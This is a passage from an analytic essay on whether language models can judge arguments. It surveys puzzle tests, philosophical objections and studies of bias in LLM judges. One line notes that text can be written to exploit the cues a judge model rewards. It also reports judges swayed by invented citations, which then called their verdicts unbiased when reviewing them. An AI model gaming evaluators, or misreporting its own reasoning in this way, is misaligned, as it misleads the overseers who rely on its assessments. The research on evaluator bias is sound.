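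Collins and Thorne received 14 human answers. They dropped two because they gave no explanation and two because they focused on disputing the standard solution. These exclusions don't explain the result. Suppose all four had missed the point about goats. If people and models were equally likely to think of it, all ten mentions would come from people only about once in 130,000 such tests. However, that calculation treats the 20 models as independent, and 14 of them came from four companies.

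The reason the answers differed is less clear. Collins and Thorne explained the original problem and its solution to the human respondents before asking the question, but gave the models only the prompt. Someone who has just heard the solution and then gets the same problem with an apocalypse added will naturally wonder why it was added. The prompt also omits the contestant's goal, which in the Monty Hall game is usually to win the car. If that is the goal here, the models were right, and one of the ten people pointed out that the standard logic would still apply to someone who wanted the car. Two others wrongly thought that the remaining boxes had equal chances.

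A better test would pair the apocalypse with a detail that makes no difference, such as playing the game on a Tuesday. Otherwise a respondent could do well by treating every odd detail as a clue. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that were worded like riddles but had no trick. The models looked for an inventive answer in 49.7% of these trials, compared with 82.7% for real riddles. So models can find a hidden meaning where there is none, as well as miss one, which suggests that they sometimes respond to the type of question a prompt resembles rather than to the question itself.

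### Do newer models still fail?

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the apocalypse prompt differently within a year or two because people would have discussed it. This makes their explanation hard to refute, since they can attribute continued failure to models' inability to cope with new questions and success to the question no longer being new. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the prompt on current models, and a success now wouldn't show whether the models had learned from those discussions or could handle new questions. Testing the explanation requires puzzles that are new to the models.

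Some results support Collins and Thorne, who use the term "overshadowing" for cases where people have repeated a standard answer so often that a model gives it even when it no longer fits. For example, Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%, as if this were the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested for the same problem more systematically, with 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions.

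*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) comes closest to retesting the apocalypse prompt. In its version of Monty Hall, one door hides a "golden sheep", which the contestant wants and only the contestant can recognise. The other two hide an ordinary sheep and a car. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens one of the remaining two that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do. The opened door reveals the ordinary sheep.

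- If the contestant had picked the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one.
- If the contestant had picked the car, the host would reveal the ordinary sheep only half the time.
- The contestant can't have picked the ordinary sheep, since it was behind another door.

The golden sheep is therefore twice as likely as the car to be behind the contestant's door, and the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching, although the prompt specified which prize the contestant wanted. Across the study, models averaged 0.96 on textbook probability problems but 0.59 on counterintuitive ones, and accuracy fell by over 20% when the researchers disguised famous paradoxes.

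However, the same study contains evidence that improvements don't come only from new human writing. The researchers tested each model with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. On the counterintuitive problems, the reasoning versions generally did better, and the best of them, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 0.84. Two versions of one model have probably learned from much the same text, so new text is unlikely to explain the difference.

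chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a personal newsletter, reports a similar pattern on a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. Every GPT model failed with reasoning turned off, and all but one passed with it on. This is a single question in an informal test, but like the apocalypse prompt it depends on a purpose that the question leaves unstated. You can't wash a car that you have left at home.

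*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares 51 models on pencil-and-paper logic puzzles. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of them. OpenAI's o3 solved 3% in early 2025, and success rates rose sharply from about November 2025 with the GPT-5 family and other reasoning models. People had been publishing such puzzles for decades, so new human writing in 2025 probably doesn't explain the jump. Changes in how developers trained the models and in how much computation the models used to reach an answer are more likely causes.

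### Answers that nobody had written down

Mathematical discoveries are a harder test for Collins and Thorne's argument, because a model can't copy a proof that no one has found. Avena and colleagues conclude that models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners, but cite several research-level contributions by AI.

One of these is an OpenAI proof from May 2026 about sets of points in a plane with many pairs exactly one unit apart. Three points can all be one unit from each other, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four points can't. For large sets, the maximum number of pairs one unit apart is hard to work out.

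OpenAI's proof certainly drew on human work, since mathematicians had posed the problem and written about it for decades. But the result was new to mathematicians, and models could not have produced it if they improved only when humans wrote the solutions down. The strong version of the claim, that models only repeat human writing, is therefore false, at least in mathematics.

Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics may be another example of what they call hypernormal science, because mathematicians agree almost completely about what counts as a proof. In hypernormal science, researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Collins and Thorne give molecular biology as their example, and they already allow that machines can contribute to such work. Collins had also accepted that machines can master games with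 exhaustively defined rules, such as chess, by playing millions of games against themselves.

This reply has some merit. A program that checks proofs can tell a model whether it has succeeded, much as the rules of chess determine who has won, and no such program exists for the puzzle about Aunt Dahlia. But Collins and Thorne say that work in a hypernormal field is limited only by time and resources and needs no creativity, which describes mathematical research poorly. The rules determine which steps are legal, but they leave an enormous number to choose from, and choosing well requires some way of assessing which steps are promising, whether or not we call it judgement.

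The reply could also become circular. Collins and Thorne write that if computers do generate new knowledge in some domains, those domains "must be close to being hypernormal". If a machine's success is enough to show that a field is hypernormal, no discovery could count against their view. To avoid this, they would have to classify fields in advance by how much experts disagree about methods and assumptions, then check whether machines fail where disagreement is common. Mathematical proofs can't settle that, because mathematicians disagree unusually little about whether an argument works.

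### A model at the physicists' meetings

Collins claims expertise in human knowledge, not in AI. A referee told him that his 2024 article was out of date before it appeared, partly because a newer ChatGPT had not invented any books. Collins replied that he wasn't up to date with the latest technical developments and had no hope of passing an imitation game on the subject. By his own theory, this is a reason to be cautious about his views on how models work. He thinks outside critics are useful because they identify what a machine will never do unless its builders change something, and he says everyone learns something if the critic turns out to be wrong.

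The main change he has in mind is socialisation. He suggests that a future machine might need something like a childhood in a family, much as researchers once raised apes among people to teach them language. He thinks computers are more promising candidates than apes were, but doesn't claim that it would work.

Collins and Thorne also imagine placing a model in a group of gravitational-wave physicists, where it could learn from their conversation as Collins did. They see a danger in letting models learn from speech in general, because scientists control who takes part in their discussions and nobody could do the same for large amounts of recorded talk. Membership of a single expert group would avoid this problem, but they think the model, like Collins, would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

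This objection is surprisingly mild. Collins never had that apprenticeship, yet he could find a weak point in Barish's argument and tell specialists' answers from those of other physicists. If a model in the same position did as well, its remaining shortcomings would be no reason to deny that it could judge. The experiment would also help show how much conversation matters. Researchers could give one copy of a model the group's meetings and emails and another only the group's published papers, then ask both to assess new claims before the physicists had written down their verdicts.

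## Is there a reason in principle why skill with words is not judgement?

Collins and Thorne object mainly to how models learn, so a model that joined the physicists' meetings might escape much of their criticism. Other critics think the problem is more permanent, and that skill with words would not make a system a judge however good the words were. This could mean any of three things:

- The model doesn't understand what it is assessing.
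- The model isn't accountable for its verdicts.
- The model's verdicts are unreliable.

Reliability, understanding and accountability do not imply one another. A calculator is reliable at division, but it doesn't understand what it is doing and nobody can hold it accountable for a mistake. A government minister can be accountable for a technical decision that she doesn't understand. An examiner who marks two hundred proofs in a night may understand them all and be accountable for the marks, but still be unreliable.

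### The man who answers in Chinese

In the late 1970s, AI researchers had programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man whose hamburger arrived burnt and who stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, even though this wasn't stated in the story. Some researchers claimed that the program understood the story. Searle (1980) argued against this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* by imagining himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes alone and handing back other symbols in response. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another contains questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. He gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

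The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. A computer program handles symbols only according to their form.
2. Understanding a language requires knowing what its symbols mean.
3. Rules about form are never enough to supply meaning.

It follows that running a program is never enough for understanding. SIUE's *Searle*, an outline of the argument, supports premise 3 on the grounds that the same formal system can have infinitely many interpretations.

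One reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a part can have properties that the whole lacks, just as a person's heart weighs less than a kilogram though the person weighs more. So something inside Searle might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle found this idea absurd, because the part handling Chinese would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Defenders of the reply would deny that it knows only this, so each side can accuse the other of assuming its conclusion.

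We can see what the argument implies about verdicts without settling this. Suppose the rules are good enough for the room to pass as an expert in philosophy, and people outside hand in a Chinese translation of the Aunt Dahlia argument with the failed objection to premise 1. The room would give the objection a score near zero. It would also have to score new objections correctly, so the scores the rules produce would have to depend on whether an objection succeeds, even though the man following the rules doesn't know he is marking anything.

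Searle's Chinese room thought experiment can't show that a machine's verdicts are unreliable, because it assumes that they are as good as a person's. It also gives no reason to expect one program to judge better than another, because Searle applied it even to a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, think that if a system had access only to text, its lack of understanding would eventually show. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the things they write about, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

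The octopus manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but replying "Cool idea, great job!" is enough to satisfy her. When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its reply, "You're not going to get away with this!", contained no advice.

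Their argument is roughly this:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, namely what a speaker uses the words to convey.
2. Text alone supplies only the words.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it.

They conclude that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, and add that it would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Their argument is very different from Searle's because it predicts that the system will make mistakes.

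Bender and Koller apply the prediction only to systems trained on nothing but text prediction, and they accept that other kinds of data could help. For example, a model might learn something about meaning from pairs of sentences labelled according to whether one entails the other. A collection of computer programs may also include unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input. Developers now run models' code against such tests during training, and many models learn from images too. So the argument doesn't show that current models will fail, and their success doesn't refute it. The argument has more force in subjects like ethics, where developers have no such tests to run.

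They give a weaker reason for thinking that no amount of text would be enough. People keep saying new things, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a child who has learned to add doesn't need to memorise every sum. Whether text is enough depends on how far a learner can find general rules in it. GPT-2 evidently hadn't found many, but scientists have since judged most of GPT-5.2's criticisms of scientific papers to be correct.

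Bender has since made a stronger claim. Her octopus argument included a test that the octopus could have passed. But Voices of VR quotes a 2025 book in which she and Alex Hanna write that companies sell AI as able to do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". If a task intrinsically requires a human, no test result could show that a machine had done it.

### Does a judge have to care?

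In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgment more by a system's relation to the world than by its grasp of words. He argues that judging takes commitment. A judge must treat the world as the authority on whether their ideas are right, and being right must matter to them. In his view, nothing matters to an AI system, so AI systems reckon but don't judge. One version of his definition adds that judgment must be "accountable" to the situation.

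Hauser, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence; Cloud Ethics (Dual Review)*, illustrates the problem using an early kind of medical program that might recommend boiling a kidney to cure an infection. Boiling kills the infection, but the program had too little connection with the world to register that it also kills the patient. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) applies Smith's argument to ChatGPT, describing it as able to require consistency but lacking any notion of truth.

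The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks Smith's argument still holds for current models. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (Mitchell, 2026), she writes that chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake. Joseph Lemelin draws a stronger conclusion from the work of John Haugeland, a philosopher who influenced Smith and said that computers "don't give a damn". In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) argues that understanding depends on care and the capacity to take responsibility. If so, a model that can't take responsibility can't understand.

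Some ideas of commitment are less demanding. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses SmartCredit, a program that rates a borrower called Lucie as high risk. Representing something is not enough for commitment, since we can imagine an object as red without committing ourselves to its being red. The book looks to the output's function for what would make it a commitment. The rating might count as one because its function is to determine whether Lucie gets a loan, even if the program doesn't care about her. Smith could reply that any commitment here belongs to the bank. That may be right, but it also means that Lucie has someone to hold responsible. Similarly, a journal can hold an editor responsible for a decision based on a review, whether the review comes from a model or an anonymous referee.

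Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning in situations that require judgment. This is worth fearing only if reckoning gives worse results there. It might, because someone who cares about the truth will keep checking and may notice when the usual categories don't fit. But this is a prediction about performance, and it doesn't follow from the definition of judgment. Caring can also make people worse judges, as when an author has to assess an objection to their own theory. Hauser wishes Smith had said more about people who lack judgment, since racism and sexism existed in humans long before anyone found them in algorithms.

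### Seven differences

Quattrociocchi and colleagues combine several of these objections. They divide human judgement into seven stages and describe a "fault line" between people and models at each. The table's last column shows which conclusion each fault line would most directly support if their description were correct.

| Fault line | People | Models, on this account | What it would support |
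|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text | No understanding |
| Parsing | Take in a whole situation | Cut text into fragments | Unreliable verdicts |
| Experience | Use memories, concepts and intuitions about objects and minds | Use statistical associations | No understanding, and errors about objects and minds |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own | No judgment in Smith's sense |
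| Causality | Reason about causes and alternatives | Rely on correlations | Unreliable verdicts |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an answer | Unreliable verdicts |
| Value | Have something at stake | Have nothing at stake | No accountability |

The differences that would make verdicts unreliable are also the easiest to test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn, for example, that a model may split "therapist" into "the rapist". If the split affected how the model interpreted a sentence, the mistake would show up in its answers.

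They also say that models can't suspend judgement, because even "I'm not sure" is just more text. But a model that answers "I'm not sure" has withheld a verdict. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) treats this as a separate problem. It describes how a model can avoid contradicting itself by giving a low probability to both a conclusion and its denial, and proposes a score for how far the model commits itself. Researchers can measure whether a model expresses doubt mostly when it is likely to be wrong.

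The whole list rests on a view of how models produce text. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an answer as a random walk through possible words, in which the model distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones but not true ones from false ones. This description doesn't explain how the model arrives at the probabilities. Suppose a competent mathematician has written out a new proof, followed by "This proof is". The best way to predict whether the next word is "valid" or "invalid" would be to check the proof. Calling a model a predictor doesn't tell us whether it does anything like that, so we need experiments on how models reach their verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that a model can defend a judgement only by generating more plausible text. But a philosopher also has to use more words to defend a judgement, and what matters is whether those words give good reasons.

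They call it "Epistemia" when plausible language takes the place of evaluation, and they write that it "does not depend on error rates". They worry mainly that a reader who receives a finished answer never has to evaluate anything. That is a reasonable worry about readers, but it would apply equally to a machine that was always right.

### Have you read it yourself?

In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. Few people would want to be this doctor's patient, because reports are a poor substitute for the body itself. A model seems to be in the same position. But it isn't obvious what a model has failed to encounter when it assesses an argument.

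Philosophers of art have long debated a similar requirement. Hopkins quotes Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, which says that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects". In *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, Nanay asks whether a person can properly judge the television series *Squid Game* without having seen it. If judging arguments also requires first-hand experience, and models have encountered only other people's opinions of arguments, then models can't properly judge them. Wollheim limited the principle to aesthetic value, which he contrasted with moral knowledge, so extending it to arguments needs a separate defence.

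First-hand experience doesn't have to involve the senses. Sauchelli (2023), in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, observes that most philosophers in this debate seem to allow acquaintance with literary works and with abstract structures such as theorems. Acquaintance with an argument would presumably mean going through its premises and steps rather than hearing what others thought of it. By that standard, the physicists who dismissed Weber's 1996 paper without reading it were not acquainted with its argument. A model with the full text in its prompt has access to the argument itself, but a model asked about a famous argument may repeat the argument's reputation, so a good test should use arguments that nobody has reviewed.

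Access to the text may not be enough, though. Sauchelli distinguishes acquaintance with an object from acquaintance with its properties. Someone who taps on a painting while blindfolded has encountered the painting in a sense, but not its colours. Similarly, a judge that scores arguments by length has encountered the text but not the merits of the arguments.

Lopes, in *Aesthetic Acquaintance*, explains why some second-hand sources are better than others. If a friend tells you that the Nakasendo, an old Japanese highway, is beautiful, you have only her word for it. If she shows you a photograph, you can see for yourself, because a picture can't show that the road is beautiful without showing some of the features that seem to make it so. Written arguments have a further advantage, because a complete copy of an argument is the argument itself, while a photograph is only a substitute for the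 road. Even a paraphrase of an argument is enough to judge it by if it keeps the premises and the steps, whereas a poem can't be judged from a paraphrase.

Someone might insist that real acquaintance includes the conscious experience of following an argument's steps. Models would then have real acquaintance only if they are conscious. If they aren't, they may not understand arguments as we do, but that alone doesn't make their verdicts less accurate.

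### Taking someone's word for it

Another debate about people concerns moral advice. Suppose you wonder whether it is permissible to eat meat, ask a friend, and adopt her answer without asking for reasons. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks you can gain knowledge in this way but not usually understanding. We can turn her view into an argument about models:

1. Models take their verdicts from what people have written.
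2. Accepting a verdict on someone's word doesn't give you an understanding of why it is right.
3. Judging new cases well takes that kind of understanding.

This argument does conclude that models are unreliable, at least on new cases. An example from the philosopher Karen Jones, which Hills quotes, makes premise 3 plausible. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but recognises only the obvious instances. He can sometimes follow an explanation of a subtler case, but he is bad at applying the word "sexist" to the next one. Jones thinks he should trust women who tell him that certain men are sexist. He would then know that those men are sexist without being much better at recognising sexism himself.

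However, premise 2 applies only to verdicts without reasons, and evaluative discourse is full of reasons. A referee who rejects a paper usually explains what is wrong with it. Hills also treats understanding largely as a set of abilities that people develop through practice. In the right circumstances, someone who understands why a verdict is correct can:

- follow another person's explanation of it
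- explain it in their own words
- reach the verdict from the reasons for it
- reach the right verdict in a similar case
- supply the reasons when told the verdict
- supply the reasons for the verdict in a similar case.

Researchers could test a model on all six. In the Aunt Dahlia case, Opus 4 stated why the objection fails but didn't use that reason to reach the verdict. We could test a model on a similar case by replacing Aunt Dahlia with a club's rule book. Premise 1 would be that the rule book tells members they ought to wear a tie, and premise 2 that everything in the rule book is true. A model that understood the original case should also reject the claim that the new premise 1 already commits us to an "ought".

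Hills also requires the person to judge that the verdict is right and why it is right. A sceptic could therefore accept that a model has all six abilities and still deny that it understands anything. But it is the abilities that help a judge get new cases right.

Her argument may apply better to people who use models. If they adopt a model's verdict without following its reasons, they may gain knowledge but not understanding. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives knowledge at best, which makes relying on it less than ideal, but argues that this doesn't show we would understand any more by ignoring a reliable source.

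### Arguments are made of words

According to the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism, a sentence's meaning depends on its role in reasoning, including what would justify it, what follows from it and what it rules out. When you assert something, you make a move in a shared practice and take on a commitment that others can ask you to justify. Grasping a reason then means being able to make and respond to such moves correctly. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that this theory suits language models better than theories in which language mirrors facts, partly because it lets us stay neutral about whether models have mental states.

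If inferentialism is right, a learner who fully mastered the discourse of giving reasons would thereby grasp the reasons. That would seriously undermine the claim that learning from talk teaches only how to talk. But full mastery requires knowing what follows from what, not just what people usually say next. A student who writes "this begs the question" wherever other students tend to write it hasn't learned what the phrase means.

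Inferentialism doesn't remove every doubt about models. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between the theory and how models process language. They also propose a consensus theory of truth for models, based partly on human feedback. Taken at face value, that theory implies that the objection about Aunt Dahlia would succeed if enough raters agreed that it did. A model can also defend or withdraw a claim during a conversation but may have no record of it in the next one, and a person who took on commitments that way would not be very accountable for them.

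We can reject Brandom's theory and still accept that arguments are an unusually good subject for a judge that has only words. Scientists who had read all about the TEA laser could still fail to build one, because building a laser is different from talking about it. Work in philosophy consists largely of stating positions, raising objections and answering them, so the distinction Collins and Evans draw between speaking a field's language and contributing to it is much less sharp in philosophy.

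We can usually tell from the text whether an argument's conclusion follows, but we often can't tell whether its premises are true. Collins's disagreement with Barish depended on whether LIGO's prototype had used power recycling, which Barish's argument didn't mention. Someone who has never lost anyone may find it hard to assess a premise about what grief is like. So we should expect a judge that has only words to do better on the Aunt Dahlia argument than on arguments like these.

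Some of the objections to models would also disqualify human philosophers. Philosophers learn to assess arguments mostly by reading, writing and discussing, and few of them have anything personal at stake in whether an "is" can entail an "ought". Bender and Koller could answer that philosophers first learned to speak as children, from people who shared their surroundings and attended to the same things. They cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. People and text-trained models do differ in this way. But evidence about how children learn a language doesn't show that a machine has to learn in the same way, and we can't use it to predict which arguments a machine would misjudge.

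### Can a judge be reliable without understanding?

*Are language models rational?* (2024) offers a simple case for attributing beliefs to models. Many models reliably give the right answer when asked for the capital of France, so it is natural to say that they know it, and knowing something involves believing it. The paper adds the caveat that we can learn from a dictionary even though the dictionary doesn't seem to know anything.

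A store of verdicts is like a dictionary in that it covers only what has already been entered. If a model could give the right verdict on arguments that nobody had assessed, and change its verdict when someone repaired a flaw in the argument, it would be doing more than looking up verdicts. That would be good evidence of evaluative competence, whether or not the model had beliefs or cared about the answer. Reliability on familiar kinds of argument would be much weaker evidence, because surface cues may be enough to get those right.

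## Do models' verdicts follow the argument or its surface?

A model can reach the right verdict by weighing the argument or by picking up on something that usually accompanies good arguments, such as careful wording or a respected source. The best-known study to conclude that models rely on such cues is *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave six models the text of 2,286 news sites' home pages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites' editorial standards, transparency and accuracy.

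The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They did less well on the sites it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly called about a third of those unreliable. The models were also compared with a second organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, and were often over 90% accurate on the outlets it rated most and least credible. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of its medium-credibility outlets unreliable.

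This is fairly good agreement with experts, at least on the clear cases. Loru and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the models may rely on word associations and statistical patterns from training instead of reasoning about the evidence. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues later used the term alongside their seven differences between people and models. Sapienza University's press release, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, states less cautiously that models "do not read content as a person would".

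### A poor method or an unfamiliar one?

Some of the evidence comes from asking each model to explain its verdicts in keywords and to pick out the words on the page that had decided them. For unreliable sites, the explanations often included "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and the deciding words included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". But a fact-checker who had read a site carefully might also use the keyword "conspiracy" to explain the verdict. The lists show how models describe their verdicts, which is weak evidence about how they reach them. When the models summarised the sites' content, they used much the same keywords for reliable and unreliable sites, so they don't seem to have judged by topic alone.

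The researchers also gave models only a site's web address. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the home page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address alone and 0.79 with the home page. The models may therefore be recalling the outlet's reputation for much of what looks like an assessment of the page. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the page itself assessed, though physicists also relied on reputation in dealing with Weber's 1996 paper. Reputation may even be the better guide, because a home page reveals little about who owns an outlet or whether it corrects its mistakes.

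The political errors are harder to dismiss. Among outlets NewsGuard rated reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites because the two share some vocabulary, and they don't take the errors as a sign of partisanship. Judging by vocabulary would produce this mistake, but so would absorbing other people's opinions of right-leaning outlets.

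In another experiment, 50 Italian speakers with no training in fact-checking assessed Italian news sites. Each chose five criteria from a list of six, ranked them, and rated six sites after looking at each site's home page and up to two articles. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. On the 27 sites that both the participants and Gemini assessed, Gemini identified every unreliable one but did poorly on the reliable ones. The participants' verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's, perhaps partly because the participants had only 15 to 20 minutes for the whole session.

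Gemini and the people both ranked factual accuracy first. After that, Gemini favoured transparency about ownership, which professional fact-checkers also look for, while the people gave more weight to emotive language and professional writing. So in this experiment the people relied more on style than the model did. Loru and colleagues still say that the people's emphasis on accuracy probably came from deliberate reasoning, and that the model's identical emphasis came from associations between words. They measured no difference that would justify these different explanations.

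The study therefore shows that models may judge in an unfamiliar way, but only partly shows that they judge poorly. On real websites, vocabulary, reputation and reliability tend to go together, so a judge could use any of them and reach similar verdicts. To find out which one a model uses, researchers have to test it on cases where the three differ.

### Changing one thing at a time

There are two ways to test whether a model's verdicts follow the argument. Researchers can change the wording and keep the argument, in which case the verdict should stay the same. Or they can change the argument and keep the wording as close as possible, in which case the verdict should change. A good judge has to pass both tests, because a model that gives every argument 0.9 would pass the first, and one that changes its verdict after every edit would pass the second.

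The Aunt Dahlia case would work for both. A researcher could double the length of the failed objection, or add a reference to a famous philosopher, and the score should stay near zero. The researcher could also add one word to premise 1, so that it reads "Aunt Dahlia correctly believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline". Anyone who accepts this premise accepts that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, so the objection that premise 1 already contains an "ought" now succeeds, although its wording hasn't changed.

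It can be hard to change an answer's surface without changing its merits. For cues such as prestige or a majority's opinion, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used a fixed template that left the answer itself unchanged. For length, tone and appeals to authority, a model had to rewrite the answer, so human raters checked that its perceived quality hadn't measurably changed.

Judges also change their minds for no reason. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, allow for this by sending some prompts twice. They then calculate:

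excess = share of verdicts that change when the cue is added − share that change when the same prompt is repeated

If a fake citation changes 9% of verdicts and simple repetition changes 3%, the excess is 6 percentage points.

Only one of the nine tests that Lukassen and colleagues took from earlier work changes the argument itself. It takes two answers to the same question and breaks the reasoning in the better one, but leaves its correct conclusion in place. In their example, which asks whether 3.8 is larger than 3.11, "0.8 is greater than 0.11" is a good reason for saying yes and "3.8 has fewer digits" is a bad one. A judge that attends to reasoning should now prefer the other answer, while one that looks only at the conclusion would have no reason to switch.

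### What sways current judges

Lukassen and colleagues compared two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge chose the better of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers had an excess effect of 37 and 21 percentage points on the older judges' verdicts, but at most 6 on those of the newer judges. Padding an answer now tends to count against it. However, emotional tone and citations affect the newer judges at least as much as the older ones, so a judge that passes a test for one cue may still fail a test for another.

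They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model chose it 42% of the time, down from 99%. But both answers were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. Someone who prefers a plain explanation of a maths problem to an angry one isn't obviously making a mistake. The probabilities showed that most cues mainly reversed verdicts the model had been unsure of, much as the order of two arguments matters most when they are nearly equal in quality.

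*Judging the Judges* (2026) combines both kinds of test for length. In some pairs the longer answer added only filler, and in others the researchers had cut something from the shorter one. Two Gemini models and Llama preferred the padded answers, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the longer answer was more complete, every judge chose it at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore tell useful length from padding, while the Gemini models and Llama were rewarding length itself, which only the pairs with filler revealed.

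All these cues matter most when they favour a wrong answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges one right and one wrong answer to each of 500 questions per cue, and improved the presentation of the wrong one. For example, the wrong answer might cite an invented study, or begin "It is definitively established that" while the right answer began "It is possible that". The table shows how often each judge still chose the right answer, where guessing would give 50%.

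| Judge | Confident wording | Professional formatting | Invented authority | Invented authority, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 97.6% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 91.2% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Confident wording hardly affected Opus 4.6, but invented authority did. The questions for both tests came from the same collection, so Opus 4.6 probably knew most of the answers in the authority test too. Being unable to look up a citation doesn't seem to justify the weight the models gave it. When Yin and colleagues asked them to review their own verdicts for bias, the model in a typical review recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the false answer was still relevant to the question. Opus 4 did much the same in the Aunt Dahlia case.

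Opus 4.6 corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes about invented authority when it reviewed its verdicts, and 62 when it was warned before judging. This suggests that the models often have the knowledge they need but don't use it unless prompted. However, the warning may have worked only by making the judges distrust citations. The answer with citations was always the wrong one in this test, so a judge could score 100% by rejecting every answer that cited something. Including some right answers with genuine citations would show whether the warning made the judges more careful or only more suspicious of citations.

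Anyone who knows which cues a judge rewards can write text to exploit them, so a judge that does well on ordinary writing may do much worse on text written to get a high score.

### Defining a concept and using it

Judges need to apply concepts such as "valid" and "begs the question" to particular cases. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that models often failed to use concepts they could define. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to use the scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

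The researchers named potemkin understanding after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. They assume that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which is why a short exam can test a student. They define a keystone set as a small set of questions that only someone who understands the concept would get right. In their theory, a person who answers every question in the set correctly can also sort all other examples into valid and invalid ones correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in the set correctly but sorts some other example incorrectly.

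Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystones. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one, and they misclassified about 28% of the examples they were shown. The paper reports the misclassification rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that 1 represents guessing.

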